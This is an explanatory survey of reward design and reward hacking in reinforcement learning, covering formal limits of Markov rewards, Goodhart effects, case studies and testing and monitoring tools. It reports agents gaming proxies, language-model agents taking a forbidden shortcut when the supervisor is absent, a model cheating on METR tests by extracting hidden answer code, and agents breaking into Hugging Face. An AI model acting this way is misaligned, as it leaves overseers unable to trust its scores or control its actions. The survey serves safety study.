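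In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. That makes all four policies optimal, including the two that choose the same action in both states. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must never change direction. Bowling and colleagues note that a follow-up paper resolves the two-state case by adding information to the state.

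Failures of this kind also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no matching reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

The paper also gives a method that finds a suitable reward or detects when none exists. Its experiment used a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, they chose an action that could not lead into it and relied on a slip to make progress. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of these policies. The standard reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire produced policies that were close but didn't fully match.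 The experiment supports the view that a reward can encode safety, provided the designer knows the environment and can already list the safe policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. They prove that when a task has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the task of maximising one objective subject to a limit on another. It also cannot express putting safety strictly first and using performance only to break ties.

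A second limitation is that Markov rewards cannot, in general, express caution about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5. Economists model such caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total reward. No Markov reward can reproduce that curve in its return for every possible trajectory, at least for γ of 0.5 or more, because if two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, the return of one is a straight-line function of the return of the other. Intuitively, a cautious agent needs to know how much it has already collected before it can decide whether to gamble. Skalse and Abate acknowledge exceptions in environments where only some trajectories can happen, but a reward built for one of these environments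 may not work in another.

Skalse and Abate's third limitation bears most directly on safety. Some requirements concern what the agent could do rather than what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". They prove that an ordinary reward can express such a requirement in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the requirement doesn't really depend on the environment. For example, a reward that penalises every state from which a car approaching a wall can't stop on a dry road misses some of the states from which it can't stop on a wet one. The instruction "stay able to stop" applies on both roads, but someone has to work out what it means on each.

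### When unsafe actions lose reward anyway

Training often discourages danger even if nobody designed it to, because crashed cars don't reach their destinations and fallen robots stop earning reward. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) propose conditions under which an optimal policy is also safe. They call an action non-permissible if it can't lead to the best return. They assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest reward in the task and ends the episode, while every action that isn't a failure earns more. They conclude that all unsafe actions are non-permissible, so an optimal policy never takes one.

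An optimal policy may still crash even if a crash earns the lowest reward in the task. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, needs 50 more steps to finish and gets −2 for a crash, which ends the episode. Without discounting, finishing gives a total reward of −50, so the best policy is to crash at once. Optimal policies are safe if the robot always has a safe way to continue with a higher return than crashing. At −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the return without a crash is never below −100, so any crash reward below −100 is enough if a safe way to continue always exists.

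Politowicz and colleagues limit their analysis to deterministic environments, where the current state and action fix the next state. If an action only occasionally causes a crash, the penalty also has to exceed the break-even level for rare crashes. Discounting also shrinks a delayed penalty. The car 25 m from the wall crashes 1.7 seconds later whatever it does. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.9, the crash penalty is worth only about a sixth of its full size when the car enters that state.

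Even when the policy with the highest reward is safe, training may not find a safe policy. The highway agent that Zolfagharian and colleagues tested still hit other vehicles, although its reward penalized collisions. Politowicz and colleagues supplement the reward with a shield, a safety filter that blocks any action on a user-written list of unsafe or useless actions. The list doesn't have to cover every state.

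### The weak claim and the strong claim

A reward can make a safe policy optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that such a reward exists for any policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But to write down that reward, a designer must already have the safe policy.

A fixed penalty can also prevent all violations if the task has finitely many states and actions and some policy never commits one. Such a task has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that sometimes commit violations have a minimum expected number of violations, c. If committing violations can never raise the return by more than M, any penalty above M/c per violation ensures that no optimal policy commits them. In the two-action example, if the limit is 0 instead of 0.3, any penalty above 1 works.

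The designer has to know c, which is difficult in practice because it requires knowing how rarely the rarest kind of violation happens. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) studies rewards that add a bonus for every step in a safe region, and finds no straightforward relation between the size of the bonus and the probability of staying safe. A very large bonus isn't a reliable solution, because it can produce a policy that stays safe only by never attempting the task.

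Some safety requirements cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. These include many limits on average cost and requirements about what an agent could do in any environment. A designer can often get around this by adding memory to the state or by building a separate reward for each environment.

A high return under a given reward doesn't by itself establish safety. This weak claim holds despite all of these objections, except in tasks where someone has shown that any unacceptable level of violations would lower the return by more than the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. Showing this requires knowing how often violations happen and how much they lower the return, which the return alone doesn't reveal.

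## Misspecified reward: when optimisation favours unsafe behaviour

When a safe policy and an unsafe one earn the same return, training may still produce the safe one, by luck or because of a bias in the algorithm. With some reward functions, the unsafe policy earns a higher return, and the better the algorithm maximises return, the more likely it is to find that policy.

### Silent rewards and wrong rankings

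Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per second and nothing else affects its reward. It can drive through a playground or around it. If both routes take 60 seconds, they earn the same reward even though one is dangerous, and any penalty for entering the playground, however small, would make the detour score higher. If the playground route takes only 50 seconds, it scores 10 points more. The reward is then misspecified because it favours the dangerous route, and the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to make the detour score higher.

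A reward function that leaves out a safety requirement scores safe and unsafe policies equally if meeting the requirement takes no extra time or effort, but favours the unsafe policy if it takes time or effort that the reward penalises. The same reward function can therefore produce a tie in one environment and a wrong ranking in another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but not the passengers' comfort. Hard acceleration gets the car there sooner, so a policy trained on this reward may learn to drive roughly.

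*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates faults in the reward from loopholes in the environment, such as a bug in a simulator. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a loophole by repairing the environment. According to the paper, the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers speak of reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the reward used in training, called the proxy, with a true reward that expresses what the designer wants. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

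$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable on a pair of policies, π and π′, if switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Ties don't count, so a proxy that gives both policies the same return is not hackable on that pair.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two.

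Even the unhackable proxy fails once the robot can choose at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, while policy B always cleans the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic on 99% of days. The proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, so A scores 2 and B scores 1.99. The owner also values a clean kitchen, so A is worth 2 to the owner and B is worth 2.99. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher because it includes B's small loss in the attic but not its much larger gain in the kitchen.

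Two rewards are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher return under one never lowers the return under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result holds even among policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum. With a finite set of policies, there is always at least one unhackable pair outside these two cases.

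The definition of unhackability is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not training would ever move from one policy to the other. The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy is safe under every possible course of training, but not how often training goes wrong.

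### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can first raise the true return and then lower it.

1. Describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This list of numbers, called its occupancy measure, is a point in a space with one dimension per state and action.
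2. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Policies that never randomise lie at its corners.
3. A reward is an arrow in the same space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in the arrow's direction, multiplied by the arrow's length.
4. Training starts at a point inside the solid and moves roughly along the proxy's arrow. If the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, the true return rises too.
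5. When the point reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return.
6. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

In a constructed example, a warehouse robot has 4 units of battery a day. Moving a pallet uses 1 unit, and inspecting a shelf for loose loads uses 3. The proxy reward gives 1 point for either job, but moving a pallet is worth 1 point to the owner and an inspection is worth 4. The robot starts by doing nothing.

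| Stage of training | Pallets a day | Inspections a day | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery fully used | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| End | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At first the robot does more of both jobs, because the proxy gives equal reward for them. Once it uses the whole battery, it can increase its proxy reward only by replacing inspections with pallets, three for each inspection. Each swap adds 2 proxy points but reduces the value to the owner by 1.

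### When stopping early is provably safe

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer can avoid the fall by stopping in time, if they know a limit θ on the angle between the two arrows. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{length of the proxy's arrow}$$

where the arrow's length includes only the directions in which policies can differ. A low gain per unit of distance means that the policy is moving at a wide angle to the proxy's arrow, so it could be moving away from the true one.

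In the warehouse, the proxy reward's vector is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41, and the true reward's vector is (1, 4). The angle between them is 31 degrees, so training should stop when the gain falls below 0.73. The gain is 1.41 while the robot is adding jobs to its day and 0.63 once it starts swapping one job for another. The rule therefore stops training at one pallet and one inspection, just before the true return would fall.

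Stopping can also forgo gains in true return. If the owner valued a pallet at 4 and an inspection at 1, the angle would still be 31 degrees and the rule would stop at the same point. The true return there would be 5, but further training would have raised it to 16. A designer who knows only the angle can't distinguish between these owners.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true return fell late in training in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The results show that optimising a wrong reward often doesn't cause a fall, but because the rewards were random, 19.3% is not an estimate of how often rewards written by people would cause one.

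The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and in the worst case the rule then does no better than training to the end. Estimating the angle requires some way to judge the true reward, such as expert opinion on a sample of behaviour. The method also requires the occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

Karwowski and colleagues also found less reward hacking in short-sighted agents, meaning those with a low discount factor. But a low discount factor can make the best controller unstable, so a designer who shortens the horizon to limit reward hacking may lose stability.

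### When the reward itself is learned

Developers often train a reward model on examples or human judgements instead of writing a reward. They can measure the model's average error, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of a 2025 paper written with five co-authors, calls a small error combined with a bad policy an *error-regret mismatch*. Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

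Suppose good answers from a chatbot deserve a score of 1 and harmful ones 0. One training example in 100,000 is a harmful answer written in an odd style, and the reward model wrongly gives it 1.1. This adds only 0.000011 to the average error. But a chatbot trained to maximise the learned reward gives that answer every time it can, and its regret is 1. The average error was small because such answers were rare in the training data, but optimisation made them common.

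Lukas and his co-authors call a set of training data safe if every reward model with a small enough error on that data leads to a policy with low regret. If the data cover every possible case, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but the error required shrinks with the probability of the rarest case. A chatbot has so many possible answers that the required error may be too small to achieve.

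Collecting different data may not help. If there are 1,000 distinct styles of harmful answer, at least one of them makes up at most 0.1% of the harmful examples, whatever the mix. The paper proves that when enough bad policies have nothing in common, no distribution of training data is safe.

The paper also proves that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model doesn't remove the problem if that model is unlikely enough to give the bad answers. Such answers rarely appear in the data, so the reward model can overrate them by enough to outweigh the penalty.

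These are worst-case results, so a dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. The results still make Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule harder to apply to learned rewards, because a small average error on the training data doesn't by itself limit the angle between the learned reward and the true one.

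### Agents that abruptly change strategy

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known early case, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for making progress. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

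Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures systematically by training policy networks of very different sizes on nine proxies they wrote for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid). The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those five it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

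In one traffic task, the policy controls a car joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks merge the car, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger networks stop it on the slip road.

Suppose 20 cars each have 1,000 m to travel, and the reward is their average speed. If one car merges, all 20 drive at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 m/s, because the stationary car adds only a single zero to the average. But once that car has waited five minutes, the average travel time is already 53 seconds, and the car still hasn't arrived.

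Watching small networks would have given a designer little warning that the true reward would fall. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most of the tasks where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tested did poorly on at least one task.

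More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without flying.

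The true reward in these experiments did not always measure safety. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so the policy counted as misaligned was medically safer. Pan and colleagues deliberately hand-picked proxies that were wrong, so five in nine is not a general failure rate. Their results are good evidence that a more capable agent can serve its designer worse, but weaker evidence that it becomes more dangerous.

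### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for self-driving cars without training any policies. They compared a car that stays parked, one that arrives safely and one that crashes halfway. Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine rewards for which the researchers could do the calculation ranked the crash above staying parked.

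For the other two, they worked out how much risk the reward accepts. The break-even point is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points per km on a 10 km trip, loses P points if it crashes, and earns nothing if it stays parked. A safe trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 − P. If P is below 50, crashing halfway scores more than staying parked. If P is above 50, driving still scores more than parking on average, as long as the car crashes less than once every P/10 km. With a penalty of 1,000, that limit is one crash every 100 km. Lowering it to one crash every million kilometres requires a penalty of 10 million.

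Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers crash in the United States. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

One of the nine came from a paper about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. More importantly, it covers only the rewards, not how the cars trained on them drove. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the learned driving. They suggest that trial and error explains this, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well.

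That process can hide a bad reward without fixing it. The adjusted reward suits one algorithm and one length of training, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train longer after settling on it. The traffic experiments show how a stronger agent could then find a strategy that the weaker one missed.

One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it would teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

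### Language-model agents in small grid worlds

All of these agents learned their tasks from scratch. A language model starts with broad knowledge, so it might infer what the designer wants even if the reward is wrong. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by converting AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test tasks, into text. In some of these tasks, the agent can train on an observed reward that differs from a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants.

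In the Absent Supervisor task, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalises crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, so the shortcut gets a higher reward than the safe route when the supervisor is absent. The table shows scores for four models without training on the task, and for two smaller models after training. The highest possible score is about 40 on both measures.

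| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | about 40 | about 25 |

The first four rows are weak evidence of reward hacking because the models may not have known the rule. The prompts did not mention the goal, the reward or the forbidden tile, and the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

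Çağatan and Zhao tested this explanation on Boat Race, a task inspired by the same failure as CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction but is meant to complete laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

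A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, in a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. Before training, all four sizes scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward, with no comparable gap between the two. After training on Absent Supervisor, the observed reward was well above the hidden reward at every size. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap narrowed at 14 billion parameters, but their rounded figures show a gap of about 15 points at both 7 and 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter run also stopped before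 training had settled.

Optimising the observed reward therefore widened the gap, as the paper reports. But the hidden reward also rose in the larger models, because they learned to reach the goal. In the warehouse example, by contrast, more training lowered the true return.

In Boat Race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, earning about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1 in observed reward. If the episodes were equally long, the problem seems to be that the observed reward barely distinguishes the two behaviours, rather than that it ranks them wrongly. The smaller models found the back-and-forth movement first and had little incentive to switch to laps.

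Models can learn bad behaviour even when the observed and hidden rewards are the same. In Island Navigation, the third task, the rewards match, yet the smaller models learned to walk into the water. The agent loses 1 point per step and the water ends the episode, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering. Reaching the goal scores better still, but only one run, with the 14-billion-parameter model, learned to do it. In the fourth task, which changes the layout after training, all the larger models succeeded.

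Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the model to explore, and showing it more of its own history. None changed the outcome. A small entropy bonus had no useful effect, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. They used toy tasks and fairly small models, and left it to future work to show that the results carry over to agents that write code or use tools.

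### Cheating on a capability test

Much stronger models also exploit the way people score them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

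| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is about 24 times as long. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and says it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

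When a model cheats on a test, a high score no longer shows that it did the work. This is the same problem as a misspecified reward, because a test score is a proxy for ability. However, METR observed the cheating during testing and did not trace it to a particular reward used in training. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents from training, so it doesn't establish whether a training reward caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*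 lists that question among those a fuller inquiry should answer.

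## How to tell the three apart in practice

A high score may come from a flawed reward or from cheating, so testers have to measure stability and safety without relying on the reward. The table gives a basic set of measurements.

| Question | Measurement | How to take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it effective? | Average return | Run many episodes under the scoring conditions |
| Is it stable? | Recovery after a push | Disturb each variable that matters and time its return |
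| | Steady-state error | Average the distance from the target once the machine has settled |
| | Drift | Run for several times the length of a training episode |
| Is it safe? | Violation rate | Count the episodes that enter a forbidden state |
| | Severity | Record the speed, force or duration of each violation |
| | Smallest margin | Record the closest approach to each limit, including in clean episodes |

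### Testing policies A, B and C

The three constructed CartPole policies all earn 500 points in a 10-second episode. Policy A stays centred, B lets the cart drift at 0.2 m/s, and C swings the pole out to 10 degrees on either side.

| Measurement | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Violations in 10 seconds | none | none | none |
| Average pole angle | about 0° | about 0° | 6.4° |
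| Smallest pole margin | about 12° | about 12° | 2° |
| Cart's distance from the middle at 10 seconds | about 0 m | 2.0 m | small |
| 3-degree push at the worst moment | recovers | recovers | ends the episode |
| 20-second run | completes it | leaves the track at 12 seconds | completes it |

The return and the violation count cannot distinguish the three policies. You can identify B by the cart's position and the longer run, and C by the pole's angle and margin.

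Push tests can miss both problems. If a tester shifts the cart by 10 cm, A brings it back and B leaves it 10 cm off course, but a tester who records only the pole will see both recover. A 3-degree push in a fixed direction takes C's pole immediately past its limit only if the pole already leans more than 9 degrees that way, which is true about 14% of the time. Three such pushes at random moments would all fail to do this 63% of the time. The smallest margin reveals C's problem in every run, without any push.

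We also need to know how the margin changes over time. A cart parked 2.0 m from the middle has the same 0.4 m margin as B's cart after 10 seconds, but B's cart will leave the track two seconds later. Varying the starting position is another way to detect B's drift. If the cart starts 1 m from the middle on the side it drifts towards, it leaves the track after 7 seconds, within a normal episode.

### Repeated tests on a real cart-pole

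Lange and colleagues found that a single test run can make the wrong policy look best. During training on their physical cart-pole, they ran each new policy once, for up to 400 steps (20 seconds). In one training run, the policy from episode 74 had the lowest average cost and brought the pole upright in 59 steps. They then tested that policy and four later ones in five more runs each, with each run starting from a random position and lasting up to four minutes.

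| Training episode | Steps until first upright | Steps until upright for good | Average error afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 1.68° |
| 105 | 70.4 | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| 134 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| 160 | 76.2 | 91.0 | 1.23° |
| 206 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 1.27° |

"Upright" means within 10 degrees of vertical. Policy 74 no longer had a clear lead in reaching that range, and policy 134 took the fewest steps to settle there. The four-step difference between the two policies is well within the variation between runs. Policy 134's average error was 0.44 degrees smaller, which is more than that variation can explain, since each policy's error varied by less than 0.1 degrees.

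Policy 74 did better on average cost because most of the cost comes from the swing-up, so a fast swing can outweigh less accurate balancing. Later policies also had a harder start. Each test began where the last training episode had stopped, after a pause to update the network. As the data grew, the pauses got longer and the pole lost more of its remaining swing.

Policy 105 looked fine in its single run but dropped the pole in several of the longer ones. Its average error is still lower than policy 74's, because the calculation for a policy that settles late starts 20 steps after the pole comes upright for the last time, which leaves out the earlier falls. A tester who looked only at the first and last columns would prefer policy 105 to policy 74.

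### How much clean episodes can rule out

Even a policy that passes every repeated test may have a rare failure. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

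A thousand clean episodes therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes would pass that test 90% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, or 83 hours of 10-second CartPole runs. If one episode fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of episodes, and the same claim requires about 47,000 episodes.

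The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Policy B would complete 30,000 ten-second episodes without a violation if each started near the middle, but it would leave the track in every 12-second run.

Testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of starting states are risky, the policy fails in 1% of episodes that begin there, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so random testing needs 10,000 episodes on average to find a failure, while testing only the risky starts needs 100. Testers can still estimate the overall rate by multiplying the failure rate in risky starts by how common those starts are. But they don't know that the other 99% of starts are safe, and ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 among them takes about 30,000 more episodes.

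### Searching for faulty episodes

STARLA, the testing tool that Zolfagharian and colleagues built, uses a genetic algorithm to look for episodes in which an agent breaks a safety requirement. For their CartPole agent, the search worked as follows:

1. **Group similar states.** The agent estimates the future reward of each action, called its Q-value. STARLA treats states as equivalent if their Q-values match after rounding, which reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups.
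2. **Learn what faults look like.** A classifier learns from 2,111 recorded episodes, 611 of them from the agent's training, to predict a fault from the groups of states an episode visits.
3. **Create new episodes.** The algorithm joins parts of two episodes where their states fall in the same group. Occasionally it changes a state slightly and lets the agent continue from there.
4. **Select and repeat.** It keeps the most promising episodes, using the predicted chance of a fault as one of its criteria, for up to 10 generations.
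5. **Check the results.** It runs the final episodes and discards any that the agent would not produce.

On held-out CartPole episodes, about 97% of the classifier's fault predictions were correct (precision), and it found about 97% of the faults (recall). With a budget of 5,441 episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faults, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it found 466 faults compared with 390. These budgets exclude the 1,500 random episodes that start the search. When those are included, STARLA's lead falls from 32% to 25% in CartPole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

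The CartPole agent was also poor, keeping the pole up for an average of only 124 steps out of 200. Random testing found a fault in a third of its episodes, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The classifier was also less accurate during the search, where fewer than half of the episodes that STARLA selected and ran were faulty. STARLA had to intervene to produce some of the confirmed faults. When the agent chose a different action from the planned one, STARLA showed it the planned state instead of the real one. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the two states were usually similar and that real sensors are imprecise.

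The search also produced readable rules about when the agent fails. According to one, the cart leaves the track after it gets close to the right edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right, because the agent then has to push right to keep the pole from falling. An engineer can use this rule to see which situations to add to training, which isn't possible from a failure rate alone.

### Predicting violations during a run

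SMARLA, a later tool from Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses a similar grouping of states to warn of violations while the agent is running. At each step, a set of decision trees uses the groups of states visited so far to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%. The table gives results for 1,000 test episodes per task.

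| Task | Violations | Predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3.1 |

In CartPole, the average warning came about two seconds before the cart left the track. On the highway, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Waiting for the lower end of the interval to reach 50% removed all the false alarms in CartPole but delayed the average alarm by 16 steps.

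False alarms would matter more for a safer agent. The CartPole monitor raised a false alarm in about 1.2% of safe episodes. At that rate, if only one episode in 1,000 contained a violation, there would be about 12 false alarms for every episode with a violation. The monitor also needs examples of violations to learn from. The CartPole agent produced 215 in 2,200 training episodes, but a safer agent might produce none.

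Because SMARLA uses only Q-values, it may miss dangers that don't affect the agent's expected reward. In CartPole, the agent stops earning reward when the cart leaves the track, so the Q-values are likely to reflect that danger. They might not reflect the danger of a robot passing too close to people if the robot loses no reward for it. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every test episode run to its end, so they did not test whether intervening after an alarm would prevent the violation.

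### Finding different strategies within one policy

A policy may use different strategies in different situations, and an average over all its episodes can hide a dangerous one. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, looked for such strategies in a policy trained on Mountain Car. They ran it from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer at every step. They compressed each set of 64 numbers to 13 and grouped stretches of the runs that followed similar paths.

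This produced 42 clusters. Without the compression, the same method produced 17, so the number of clusters depends partly on the method and is not a count of the policy's strategies.

The most useful clusters lay where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one run, the car accelerated right as if heading for the goal, then went back to the left hill. Remman and Lekkas suspected this was a mistake. When they forced the first action to be left instead, the return rose from 17 to 22. In another run, forcing the car to accelerate right for three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

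They could call these choices mistakes because they judged them by how quickly the car reached the goal. Judging safety would require a different criterion. In Zolfagharian and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, crossing the left border is a violation, so a tester would also have to check how close the car gets to that border when it backs up the left hill. The cluster groups similar behaviour but doesn't determine which criterion applies.

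In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for starting states that make a policy's behaviour as varied as possible. Their method favours runs that differ from earlier ones in the path taken, the amount of ground covered or the policy's confidence in its actions. This can help a tester notice unusual behaviour, but how unusual a run is doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

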